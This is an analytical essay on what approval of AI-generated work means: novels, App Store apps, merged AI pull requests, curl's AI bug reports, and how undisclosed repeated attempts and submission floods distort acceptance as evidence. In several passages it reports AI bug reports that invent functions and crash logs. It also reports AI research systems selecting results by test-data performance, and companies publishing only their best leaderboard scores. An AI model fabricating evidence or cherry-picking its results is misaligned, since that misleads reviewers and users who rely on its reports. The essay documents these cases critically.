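Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short passages partly because they thought the models of the time could not sustain quality, plot and theme over thousands of words without human help. They expected this to change, and argued that passages are still a fair place to start because novelists also write in pieces and revise. If a person planned the book and joined the pieces together, good passages could become a good novel. Fine-tuning the model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, compared with about $25,000 for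 one of the human writers, but the $81 does not include planning and editing.

Tests with longer texts have been less favourable to AI, though none involved a complete original novel. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) gave keen readers of fiction a human and an AI translation of the same 8,000-word book excerpt. When they read for immersion, they preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, a margin that could easily be due to chance. When they read closely, they preferred it in 522 of 772 comparisons (68 per cent) and praised it for naturalness and for "having soul". Automatic scoring methods, including AI judges, all favoured the AI translations. The AI did not have to devise the plot, characters or order of events, because the original author had supplied them.

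Scripts adapted from novels also start with an existing story. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared human and AI scripts for episodes from six novels, and overall they preferred the human ones. A trained library of writing skills narrowed the gap. The one professional screenwriter among the readers preferred the improved AI version in 9 of 15 pairs, so the result partly depended on who was judging.

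These results go out of date quickly. The models in the 2025 study came out in 2024, and later ones may handle long plots much better. The AlphaPolis winner already suggests that a largely AI-generated novel can hold readers' interest, at least in web fiction and with a person involved.

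## What does passing app review or having code merged show?

A reviewer can test an app by running it, which isn't possible with a novel. Apple reviews every app before it enters the App Store, so approval suggests the app at least worked when someone tried it. Apple mostly lets users decide whether the app is worth having. Maintainers of shared software projects are harder to satisfy, because they may have to fix and update any code they accept for years.

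### What Apple checks

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* cover safety, performance, business, design and legal matters. Apple scans each app for malware and rejects apps that crash, have obvious technical faults or still contain placeholder text. Developers must publish a privacy policy and get users' consent before collecting their data. Other rules deal with content and payment, including bans on fake location trackers and on loan apps that charge more than 36 per cent a year.

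An app can meet all these requirements and still be of no use to anyone. The guidelines do set a low bar for usefulness and originality. They exclude apps that aren't "particularly useful, unique, or 'app-like'" and say that the store already has enough flashlight and fortune-telling apps. In June 2026 Apple added language against apps that "do not add value to the App Store", as Mendes reported in *Apple tightens App Store rules against apps that 'do not add value'* (2026). According to TechNews' *蘋果出手清理低級 App，手電筒、算命、放屁類將被下架* (2026), Apple may now remove apps that go a long time without updates or fail to attract users. Apple can only apply this rule after approval, because a reviewer can't know either of these things when a developer submits an app.

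A rejection may have little to do with quality either. Apple's rules forbid apps from downloading or running code that changes what they do, because users would then get something different from what the reviewer approved. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple's App Store, and Apple is fighting back* reports that Apple removed Anything, an app that builds small tools from written requests, on 30 March 2026. Apple objected to how the app ran new code, so the removal is not evidence that its AI wrote bad code.

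### The surge in new apps

The number of new apps has risen sharply since 2025, after years of decline. The usual explanation is vibe coding, in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and an AI tool writes the code. The estimates below come from the research firm Sensor Tower. The Information published the first-quarter figure, and the others appear in *'Vibecoded' apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star.

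| | New apps | Change on a year earlier | Downloads of all apps | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 600,000 | +30% | 35.4 billion | +3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 235,800 | +84% | not given | not given |
| First half of 2026 | about 560,000 | doubled | 17.6 billion | +2% |

Sensor Tower counted new apps that Apple had already approved, though many reports call them "submissions", including 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* and an article by TechSpot. Apple said in April that it was handling more than 200,000 submissions a week, whereas 235,800 new apps in a quarter is about 18,000 a week. Most submissions are presumably updates to existing apps or repeated attempts after a rejection. Apple's total doesn't separate these from new apps, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate. Submissions of new apps might have risen by 84 per cent too, or by much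 more if Apple became stricter.

The evidence that AI caused the surge is strong but indirect. Growth picked up after Anthropic and OpenAI released their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, in 2025. A second research firm, Appfigures, found a similar rise of 80 per cent in Apple's store in the first quarter of 2026. Digital Today reports that Appfigures' count for April was up 89 per cent in Apple's store and 104 per cent across the Apple and Google stores combined, so a change in Apple's policies is unlikely to be the main cause. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* describes a flood of requests to review new apps, from experienced developers releasing more apps and from people releasing their first.

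However, The Information calls AI tools only the "likely culprit", and nobody has counted how many of the new apps were built with them. Even a reliable count would mix very different cases, such as an experienced programmer who had an AI write a few functions and a beginner who had it write the whole app.

### After approval

App downloads rose by only 2 per cent in the first half of 2026, or about 345 million. If all of these had gone to the extra 280,000 or so new apps, each would have averaged about 1,200 downloads. The true average may be higher, because new apps can also take downloads from older ones.

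The Star reports that Marco Pérez, a Chicago software engineer who had never made a mobile app, used AI tools to build a news app that had 1,300 downloads and made about $500 in profit. His next app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week to build, had 20,000 downloads and made about $3,000. The second app is reasonable evidence that AI can help a programmer working in an unfamiliar field quickly make something people want to try, but weaker evidence of what the tools can do for someone who can't program.

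TechSpot says that most of the new apps seem to be of low quality, and mentions copies of established apps, privacy problems and apps that don't work as advertised. If so, app review sometimes misses faults that Apple's own rules forbid. But MacStories says that the mix of good and bad apps its writers receive hasn't become much worse. Neither MacStories' writers nor the people who complain about copycats see a representative sample. The writers see only apps whose developers ask for coverage, which are probably better than average, and the people who complain have probably noticed some of the worst.

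An app with few downloads isn't necessarily bad. Some people build apps for themselves or a small group, and cheaper tools make that worthwhile. An app with 50 users might do its job perfectly, but we couldn't learn that from its place in the store.

### How long review takes

Apple and some developers disagree about whether the surge has slowed review. The Next Web reports that developers waited seven to 30 days or more in March 2026, compared with one or two days in the past. The Star describes one developer who had waited about a month. Apple said that the app had needed extra technical review and that it approved the app soon after the developer resubmitted it.

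In April, Apple denied that reviews were taking longer and said they averaged 1.5 days. In October, several game studios complained anonymously of waiting up to several weeks, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down by a flood* (2026). Apple again said reviews averaged 1.5 days, by then for 378,000 submissions a week. It said that minor updates took 14 hours on average, that it was prioritizing updates, and that some new apps took longer.

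Both sides could be right. About 21,500 new apps a week entered the store in the first half of the year, a small fraction of all submissions, so quick decisions on updates could hide slow ones on new apps. But month-long waits can't be typical unless Apple's average leaves out time spent in the queue, which The Next Web says accounts for most of the delay. If 21,500 apps a week each waited 30 days, they alone would bring the average for all submissions to about 1.7 days.

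Apple also told the New York Times that it reviewed 90 per cent of submissions within 48 hours. That figure includes rejections, so it measures review speed, not how hard it is to get in. TechSpot wrote that Apple "approves" 90 per cent in that time, which would wrongly imply that it rejects very few. The studios also complained that some rejections seemed automated and rested on mistakes. Apple says that a person reviews every submission, with growing help from AI tools.

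### Would maintainers accept AI patches?

A user who dislikes an app can delete it, but a maintainer who accepts a bad patch (a change to a project's code) may have to work around it for years. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, doesn't measure this long-term burden. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. An AI system writes a patch for each problem, and automated tests check whether the patch works.

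METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied in 2026 whether maintainers would accept the patches that pass. Four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted months or years earlier. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI.

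The maintainers would have accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches. Like conference reviewers, they didn't always agree with an earlier decision, although standards may also have changed since then. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. For example, a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't properly fix the problem.

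Acceptance is a stricter measure than the benchmark here partly because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection, so a model's unadjusted acceptance rate could not exceed its benchmark score. This seems fair, since maintainers who looked at failed patches for 27 problems found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a good patch. Maintainers also consider whether the code is readable and what else it might affect, while the tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

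The comparison with people is less even. The projects had already accepted the human patches, often after the programmer had revised them in response to comments, while the AI systems had one attempt and no feedback. METR made one allowance for the AI systems by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests, though projects normally want tests with a patch. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

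A yes-or-no decision can also hide progress. Claude Opus 4's patches were hardly more acceptable than those of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of them worked and fell short only on code quality. A maintainer can repair such a patch much more easily than one that doesn't work.

The results describe systems from 2024 and 2025 and may not hold for later ones. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, no longer measures progress among the best models, because it has flawed tests and its answers have leaked into training data (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

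### Pull requests on GitHub

Maintainers also make thousands of real decisions about AI-written code. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, and a maintainer, someone with the right to alter the project, can merge it into the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests opened by AI agents and found that 71.5 per cent had been merged.

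That average says little about any one agent, because OpenAI's Codex opened about two thirds of the pull requests. Without Codex the share falls to about 51 per cent. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) gives these figures for three of the five agents:

| Agent | Pull requests merged | Median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | under 1 hour |
| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours |
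| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours |

Codex may have written better code, but it may also have had easier tasks or users who merged its work themselves with little checking. The figures also depend on which pull requests a study includes. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) puts Copilot at 68 per cent and Codex at 77.9 per cent, a much smaller gap.

Merge rates depend heavily on the type of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports that people merged 84 per cent of the agents' changes to documentation, 64 per cent of their bug fixes and 55 per cent of their attempts to make programs faster. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* found a similar pattern, with 66 per cent of new features merged. An agent could therefore raise its merge rate by as much as 20 points without improving, if people gave it documentation to write instead of bugs to fix. Documentation may be easier for the agents, or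 maintainers may check it less strictly because a mistake there won't break the program.

In most comparisons, human programmers have their code merged more often than AI agents do. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than ones the same people had written without it. In the five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined, the merge rate was 41 per cent for agents, almost all of them Devin, and 80 per cent for people.

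Part of that gap comes from who is allowed to merge. Without approval from anyone but the author, 61 per cent of human pull requests were still merged, usually by their authors, compared with only 12 per cent of agent pull requests. Once someone else had approved the change, projects merged 96 per cent of human pull requests and 95 per cent of agent ones.

The agents mostly failed to get that approval. In crewAI, one of the five projects, reviewers approved 31 of 283 agent pull requests and 205 of 284 human ones. Quality doesn't fully explain the gap. In some cases the project merged a code deletion when a person proposed it, but the same deletion stalled when a bot account did. Reviewers may have distrusted the bot or given its work less attention, so a low merge rate can understate what an agent can do.

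A high merge rate can overstate an AI's capability, because some merges involve little or no review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects on average merged 34.5 per cent of their agent pull requests and 30.5 per cent of their human ones with no human review. The study also notes that it is unclear what counts as independent review of an agent's work. The person who instructed the agent could be seen as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

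Many of the reviewers are also AI systems. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among pull requests from AI agents with any recorded review, 58 per cent had comments only from AI agents and 8 per cent only from people. For pull requests from people, the figures were 53 and 25 per cent. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so people probably looked at more of the code than these records show.

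Mistakes do get through. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of problems that agents introduced and that software can detect without running the code. Nearly 23 per cent of these problems were still in the latest version of the projects. The figure doesn't show whether human programmers' mistakes are removed sooner.

### curl and the flood of bug reports

AI systems also send maintainers reports of security flaws. These are easier to judge than patches in one respect, because a maintainer can check whether the flaw exists. The best-documented case is curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says the reports went from mostly worthless to mostly accurate within a year.

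curl used to pay people who found security flaws. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports that were polite, confident and wrong. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include a report about a function that didn't exist, with an invented record of a crash. Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters didn't work either, because they could open new accounts. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne, the service through which it received them.

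It returned to HackerOne in March and found that the worthless reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that nearly all of them used AI to some degree. Around 15 or 16 per cent described a confirmed vulnerability, as in 2024, before the surge in worthless reports. Many more than before described a real bug that wasn't a security risk. Developers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend.

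Ending the payments probably drove away some people who had sent junk hoping for a reward, so better AI isn't the only reason quality rose. But it can't explain why people sent twice as many reports and more of them were right. The best results came from specialists working with AI. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits the security company Aisle with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl, and mentions both its AI tools and its "team of skilled humans".

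How well an AI system does depends on what it claims to have found. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the service rated 44 of them as low in severity and one as medium. Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November reports that the project had by then confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs. Only about 11 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities were confirmed, but nearly everything the scanner found was a real fault in a program that people had examined for years. This fits Stenberg's view that AI is "great at finding bugs" but still weak at judging which ones matter for security.

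Accurate reports take more work than worthless ones, because someone has to investigate them and fix what they describe. Each can take hours or days, and in October curl was receiving about ten a day. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg argues that the project should not ignore AI-written reports, because they are typically correct and leaving real flaws unfixed would put users at risk. The project instead began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help, as he explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

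AI-assisted patches for curl have been less consistent than the bug reports. In his newsletter of 24 October 2026, Stenberg described a steep rise in such pull requests over about a month, many with long AI-written explanations. He suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents made and so struggle to answer maintainers' questions. The project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

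## How do repeated attempts change what one acceptance means?

An author whose work reviewers nearly always reject will still get something accepted after enough submissions. Suppose reviewers accept each of an author's papers with probability *p* and so reject each with probability 1 − *p*. If the decisions are independent, the probability that they reject all *N* papers is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. The only other possibility is at least one acceptance:

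*probability of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

| Chance of acceptance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 40% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

So a system that fails 99 times out of 100 will more often than not have a success to announce after 100 attempts.

### When attempts are not independent

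The formula overestimates the chance of at least one acceptance when attempts tend to fail together. Suppose a system's papers each have a 10 per cent chance of acceptance in half of all research fields and no chance in the other half. The average chance is 5 per cent, so for 100 papers the formula gives about a 99 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. If the system writes all 100 in one field picked at random, the actual chance is about 50 per cent.

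In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found this kind of clustering in mathematics. They gave AI models 68 unsolved conjectures, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and used the proof checker Lean to verify any solution. In repeated runs with varying budgets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in six out of six attempts, another in four out of four, a third in two out of four, and two more in one out of three each. It made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none of them. Overall, 14 of its 192 attempts succeeded, or 7 per cent. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, it would have solved about a dozen of these 61 conjectures, but it solved five, because more attempts don't help with a problem that is out of reach.

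Earlier attempts can also improve later ones. An author who reads the reviews and fixes the faults has a better chance the next time, so the formula gives too low a figure.

### One success in three

The AI Scientist-v2's team submitted three papers to a workshop that accepted 70 per cent of submissions, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. If three average papers each have an independent 70 per cent chance, at least one will get in 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³), so getting at least one of three accepted at this workshop is a very low bar. But three average papers would also have at most one accepted about 22 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't show that the system was worse than the average author there.

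With one of three papers accepted, the 95 per cent interval for the system's acceptance rate runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. If the true rate were at either end of that range, a result at least this extreme would happen only about one time in 40. The acceptance shows that the system could produce a paper that reviewers at this workshop liked, which nobody had shown before. Three papers are too few to tell whether it would do so one time in twenty or four times in five. Ten acceptances from thirty submissions would have given the same proportion but an interval of about 17 to 53 per cent, which would have put the system clearly below the workshop's average.

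The interval also applies only to papers that people had already selected. Reviewers never saw 34 of the team's 37 write-ups and might have liked some of them, so we can't put the success rate at one in 37. Yamada and colleagues say they submitted to no other venue, so no rejections elsewhere are missing from the record.

### The likelihood ratio

The first example in this reference compared how often reviewers accept sound and unsound papers, and the same method works for capable and weak systems. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an acceptance if the system is capable, divided by its probability if the system is weak. Suppose a capable system gets 40 per cent of its papers accepted and a weak one gets 5 per cent. If a system submits one paper and it is accepted, the ratio is 8. Someone who had given the system a 20 per cent chance of being capable (odds of 1 to 4) should now put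 the odds at 2 to 1, a 67 per cent chance.

Now suppose the developer makes 20 attempts and announces any success without mentioning the failures. A capable system will almost certainly succeed at least once, but a weak one has a 64 per cent chance of doing so. The ratio falls to about 1.6, and the same person should raise their estimate only from 20 to 28 per cent.

Disclosing the failures can reverse the conclusion that the announcement suggested. A weak system has a 38 per cent chance of exactly one success in 20 attempts, whereas a capable one has about a 0.05 per cent chance, since it would normally have around eight successes. The full record therefore favours the weak system by more than 700 to 1.

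Usually nobody outside the company knows how many attempts it made. If a reader thinks one attempt and 20 attempts are equally likely, the ratio is about 2, so even a moderate suspicion of undisclosed attempts removes most of the evidence. These numbers are illustrative, but the ratio will fall whenever a weak system has a fair chance of being accepted at least once by luck.

If a system keeps writing new papers of the same average quality until reviewers accept one, that paper is still as likely to be sound as if they had accepted the first one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make a related point about code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write many solutions to programming problems, then ran more thorough tests on those that passed the usual ones. Passing solutions from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. More attempts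 can produce a solution that passes, but cannot reduce the chance that a passing solution is wrong. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts still couldn't match one attempt by a stronger model.

Resubmitting the same paper is different, because it gives unsound papers several chances to be accepted. In the earlier example, reviewers accepted 60 per cent of sound papers and 15 per cent of unsound ones. If authors resubmitted every rejected paper until it had had five independent reviews, reviewers would eventually accept 99 per cent of the sound papers and 56 per cent of the unsound ones. Only about 31 per cent of the accepted papers would then be sound, instead of half.

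### Undisclosed attempts

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. Attempts can also stay hidden even if no one conceals a rejection.

The simplest way is to discard weak drafts before submitting anything. A developer who writes 50 papers and submits the best one can truthfully report one acceptance in one submission. AI research systems also do this internally. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory on an invented classification task. Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test data, favouring strong test results even when results on other data were weak. The reported result can therefore be the luckiest of several, even if no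 person selected it. In the same study, a language model checking for this and three other kinds of flaw was right 51 per cent of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74 per cent when it also had the logs and code.

A paper that a leading conference would almost certainly reject may have a good chance at a lenient workshop, and if one workshop rejects it, the author can try dozens of others. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where two committees reviewed the same papers, a single committee accepted about 23 per cent of them, but at least one of the two accepted 34 per cent. That is a large gain from one extra attempt, though less than the 40 per cent that independent decisions would give, because the committees partly agreed about which papers were bad.

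Nobody needs to hide failed songs and apps, because the public rarely notices them. Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in July 2026. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a hit, there would be at least one hit in 93 per cent of months. Many different people make these tracks, and the person with the hit may have made only one. The hit may be evidence of that person's skill, but everyone's attempts count when judging the claim that "AI can make a hit".

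People may also edit the work between attempts. Fixing a paper's problems improves its chance of acceptance, but the later attempt then tests those edits as well as the system's work. If reviewers reject a system's paper twice and accept it after a researcher has rewritten the argument, the system failed twice and deserves only part of the credit for the acceptance.

Companies have made undisclosed attempts with a human audience. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations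 too high. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but they also submitted multiple versions of their own and found that this raised scores. Publishing only the best score biases the ranking even when every vote is real and fair.

### Counting the failures in mathematics

Mathematicians have made the same complaint about announcements of AI proofs. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often don't disclose the number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". When OpenAI published ten new results on 1 August 2026, it said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

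In September an advisory group of mathematicians published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which asks companies that release many results at once to state how many problems of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve. A week later OpenAI released a much larger collection and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's recommendations. This time the number of problems attempted was also reported. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the papers formed 372 groups of results.

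That is a success rate of about 9 per cent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent of the 372 problems were solved in full, and counting only those lowers the rate to about 6 per cent. They also mention a rate of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean that the model had become worse. Solving even 6 per cent of 4,000 open problems is remarkable, but with the failures counted, a mathematician with a new problem of this kind knows that the model will probably fail on it.

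A success rate is useful only if its denominator counts the right attempts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes a project that used AI and then human experts to screen 700 Erdős problems marked as open in a database. The project classed 13 as addressed, but the AI's success rate wasn't 13 in 700, because eight of the 13 were existing published solutions that the project found. Only five solutions seemed to be new. The 700 may also have included other problems that were already solved, since nobody had checked every label.

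### Producing something once and producing it reliably

Researchers who test AI agents measure these two abilities separately. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines pass@k as the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the chance that all of them do. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that for independent attempts at one task, pass@k is the formula at the start of this section. For the same attempts, pass^k is *p* to the power *k*.

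*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave several models 507 business tasks and 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94 per cent of the tasks, more than any other model, but succeeded all 20 times on only 18 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was the most reliable, succeeding all 20 times on 48 per cent. Kimi-K3 is the better choice for someone who can recognise a correct answer and discard the rest, and Claude Opus 5 is better for someone who has to use whatever answer the model gives. An announced acceptance is evidence that a model can succeed at least once, but without the number of attempts it is hardly any evidence of how reliably the model succeeds.

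Readers can roughly estimate the most attempts a human author could have made before an acceptance, but they can't do this for an AI system. A researcher who needs months to write a paper might submit a few dozen in a decade, whereas the agents in ResearchArena wrote papers for about $9 each, so $900 would buy a hundred. It is therefore fair to ask AI developers for a complete record of attempts without asking the same of people, even though human careers are also selected from many failures. Scientists, for example, leave rejected papers off their CVs, and most songs by successful songwriters never chart.

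People also risk their reputations when they submit bad work. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports that about 70 per cent of survey respondents thought publishing rejected papers with their authors' names could deter people from submitting poor AI-written ones. Publishing rejected papers would also reveal some of the missing failures, though not the drafts that nobody submitted.

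A more persuasive objection is that a cheap system may be valuable even if it succeeds only once in a hundred attempts. In the main test by Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt, and solved two. Including the failures, each solution cost roughly $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider arguably modest for an important open problem. The model was unreliable, but mathematicians still gained two new theorems.

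Whether such a system is worth using depends on who sorts the successes from the failures, and how much time and money that takes. Lean rejected the failed proofs automatically, so the only significant cost was computing, which the people running the test paid for. Research papers have no such checker. If reviewers accept one AI-written paper in a hundred, and each paper gets three reviews of three hours, they spend 900 hours for every acceptance, or more than five months of full-time work, while the developer spends about $900. The AI Scientist-v2's team did much of the sorting itself, but a developer who wants an acceptance to announce has little financial reason to do the same.

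Even correct results can leave work for other people. Tao expects AI-generated proofs, including correct and well-written ones, to overwhelm a review system that relies on volunteers. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* objects to the "negative externalities", or burdens on other mathematicians, when companies use such results for marketing. It asks the companies to improve the papers before release and to help fund the work of understanding them, with independent nonprofit institutions deciding how to spend the money.

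## How do floods of submissions and tired gatekeepers change the bar?

The meaning of an acceptance also depends on what everyone else submits. Even if a researcher sends one honest paper to one conference, its acceptance is weaker evidence of quality if thousands of poor papers arrived at the same time. Submissions to some of the largest AI conferences have doubled in a year, and conferences tend to keep accepting about the same share.

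### Growth at a steady acceptance rate

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The programme chairs report that nearly 26,000 of them received at least two human reviews (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026, *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*).

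ICML grew just as fast. In 2025 it accepted 26.9 per cent of 12,107 submissions, according to the Wikipedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*. In 2026 it accepted 6,552 of 24,661, or 26.6 per cent, according to ICML (2026). Accepted papers therefore roughly doubled along with submissions.

*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives average acceptance rates for 25 conferences from 2021 to 2025. NeurIPS accepted 25.5 per cent of submissions on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points from year to year, and ACL accepted 21.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The rates at ICML and AAAI varied more, by about 3 points. Shan and colleagues consider the steady rates an implicit policy, but the rates could also have stayed steady because the mix of good and bad papers didn't change as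 the pool grew.

AI is only partly responsible for the growth in submissions. ICLR's organisers say that much of it came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research. But *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) reports that the management journal Organization Science has received 42 per cent more submissions since ChatGPT came out, and that its editors attribute almost all of that growth to papers written largely by AI. ICML's chairs complain of authors who submit many small variations on one theme, and say that generative AI has made this worse (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*).

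Shan and colleagues work out what happens when a conference keeps its rate fixed while weak AI-written papers flood in. Suppose people submit *N_h* human-written papers and *N_a* AI-written ones, and the conference accepts a share *a* of the total. It then has *a* × (*N_h* + *N_a*) places to fill. If nearly all the AI papers fail, human papers take nearly all of these places, so their own acceptance rate is:

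*human acceptance rate ≈ a × (N_h + N_a) / N_h = a × (1 + N_a / N_h)*

A conference that receives 10,000 human papers and accepts 25 per cent of submissions takes 2,500. If it also receives 5,000 weak AI papers, rejects them all and keeps the same rate, it accepts 3,750 human papers, or 37.5 per cent of them. It would previously have rejected the extra 1,250. It still reports an acceptance rate of 25 per cent, so an outsider would see no sign that the bar had dropped.

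A conference that kept 2,500 places instead would accept only 16.7 per cent of the enlarged pool. It would look more selective, although getting in would be exactly as hard for human authors as before. An acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to difficulty when the pool is changing.

The assumption that nearly all the weak papers fail is probably too strong. ICLR has published figures for a similar group, the roughly 20 per cent of its 2026 submissions with no author qualified to review for the conference. These are not the same as AI-written papers, though ICLR says many clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content. It rejected a quarter of the group without a full review. It accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on its programme committee, and called many of them excellent.

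Overall, papers in this group were about three eighths as likely to be accepted as the others. If ICLR accepted 28 per cent of all submissions, for example, the rate for the others would be about 32 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if the whole group had been rejected, as the formula assumes. The dilution in this example is therefore about 4 percentage points, a little over half the 7 points the formula predicts.

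### A weaker pool with the same reviewers

If a flood of submissions lowers the share that are sound, acceptance also becomes weaker evidence of soundness, even when reviewers judge each paper as well as before. As an illustration, suppose reviewers accept 50 per cent of sound papers and 15 per cent of unsound ones. If 400 of 1,000 submissions are sound, they accept 200 sound papers and 90 unsound ones, so 69 per cent of accepted papers are sound. If only 100 of the 1,000 are sound, they accept 50 sound papers and 135 unsound ones, so only 27 per cent are.

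The conference's acceptance rate also falls in this example, from 29 to 18.5 per cent. To keep it at 29 per cent, the organisers would have to accept another 105 papers, but only 50 of the rejected papers are sound. Even if they accepted all 50, just 100 of the 290 accepted papers, or 34 per cent, would be sound. However good the reviewers are, the sound share of accepted papers can't exceed the base rate divided by the acceptance rate.

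Reviewers may not stay as careful, however. Gatekeeper fatigue is the loss of care per work when submissions grow faster than the people who judge them. Suppose tired reviewers accept 45 per cent of sound papers and 25 per cent of unsound ones. The sound share of accepted papers would then be:

| | 40% of the pool is sound | 10% of the pool is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 69% | 27% |
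| Tired reviewers | 55% | 17% |

With these numbers, the weaker pool of submissions does much more damage than reviewer fatigue. Organisers can reduce fatigue by recruiting more reviewers, but that doesn't change what people submit.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI's 2026 committee had more than 28,000 members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Submissions only doubled, so there were fewer papers per member. But Biswas and colleagues worry that conferences this large have to draw on less experienced people and give them less time. ICLR's organisers share the concern about experience, since newcomers may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design or know which findings are new.

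Some editors also seem unwilling or unable to act on obvious problems. *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* (Munger, 2026) describes three requests in two months to review papers for reputable journals. Munger judged all three papers largely or substantially AI-generated, and none of the authors had fully disclosed it. The editors told him they would take no action, though he could mention his concerns in a review. He identified the AI text by its style, so he could be wrong about a particular paper, but the editors apparently didn't dispute his judgement.

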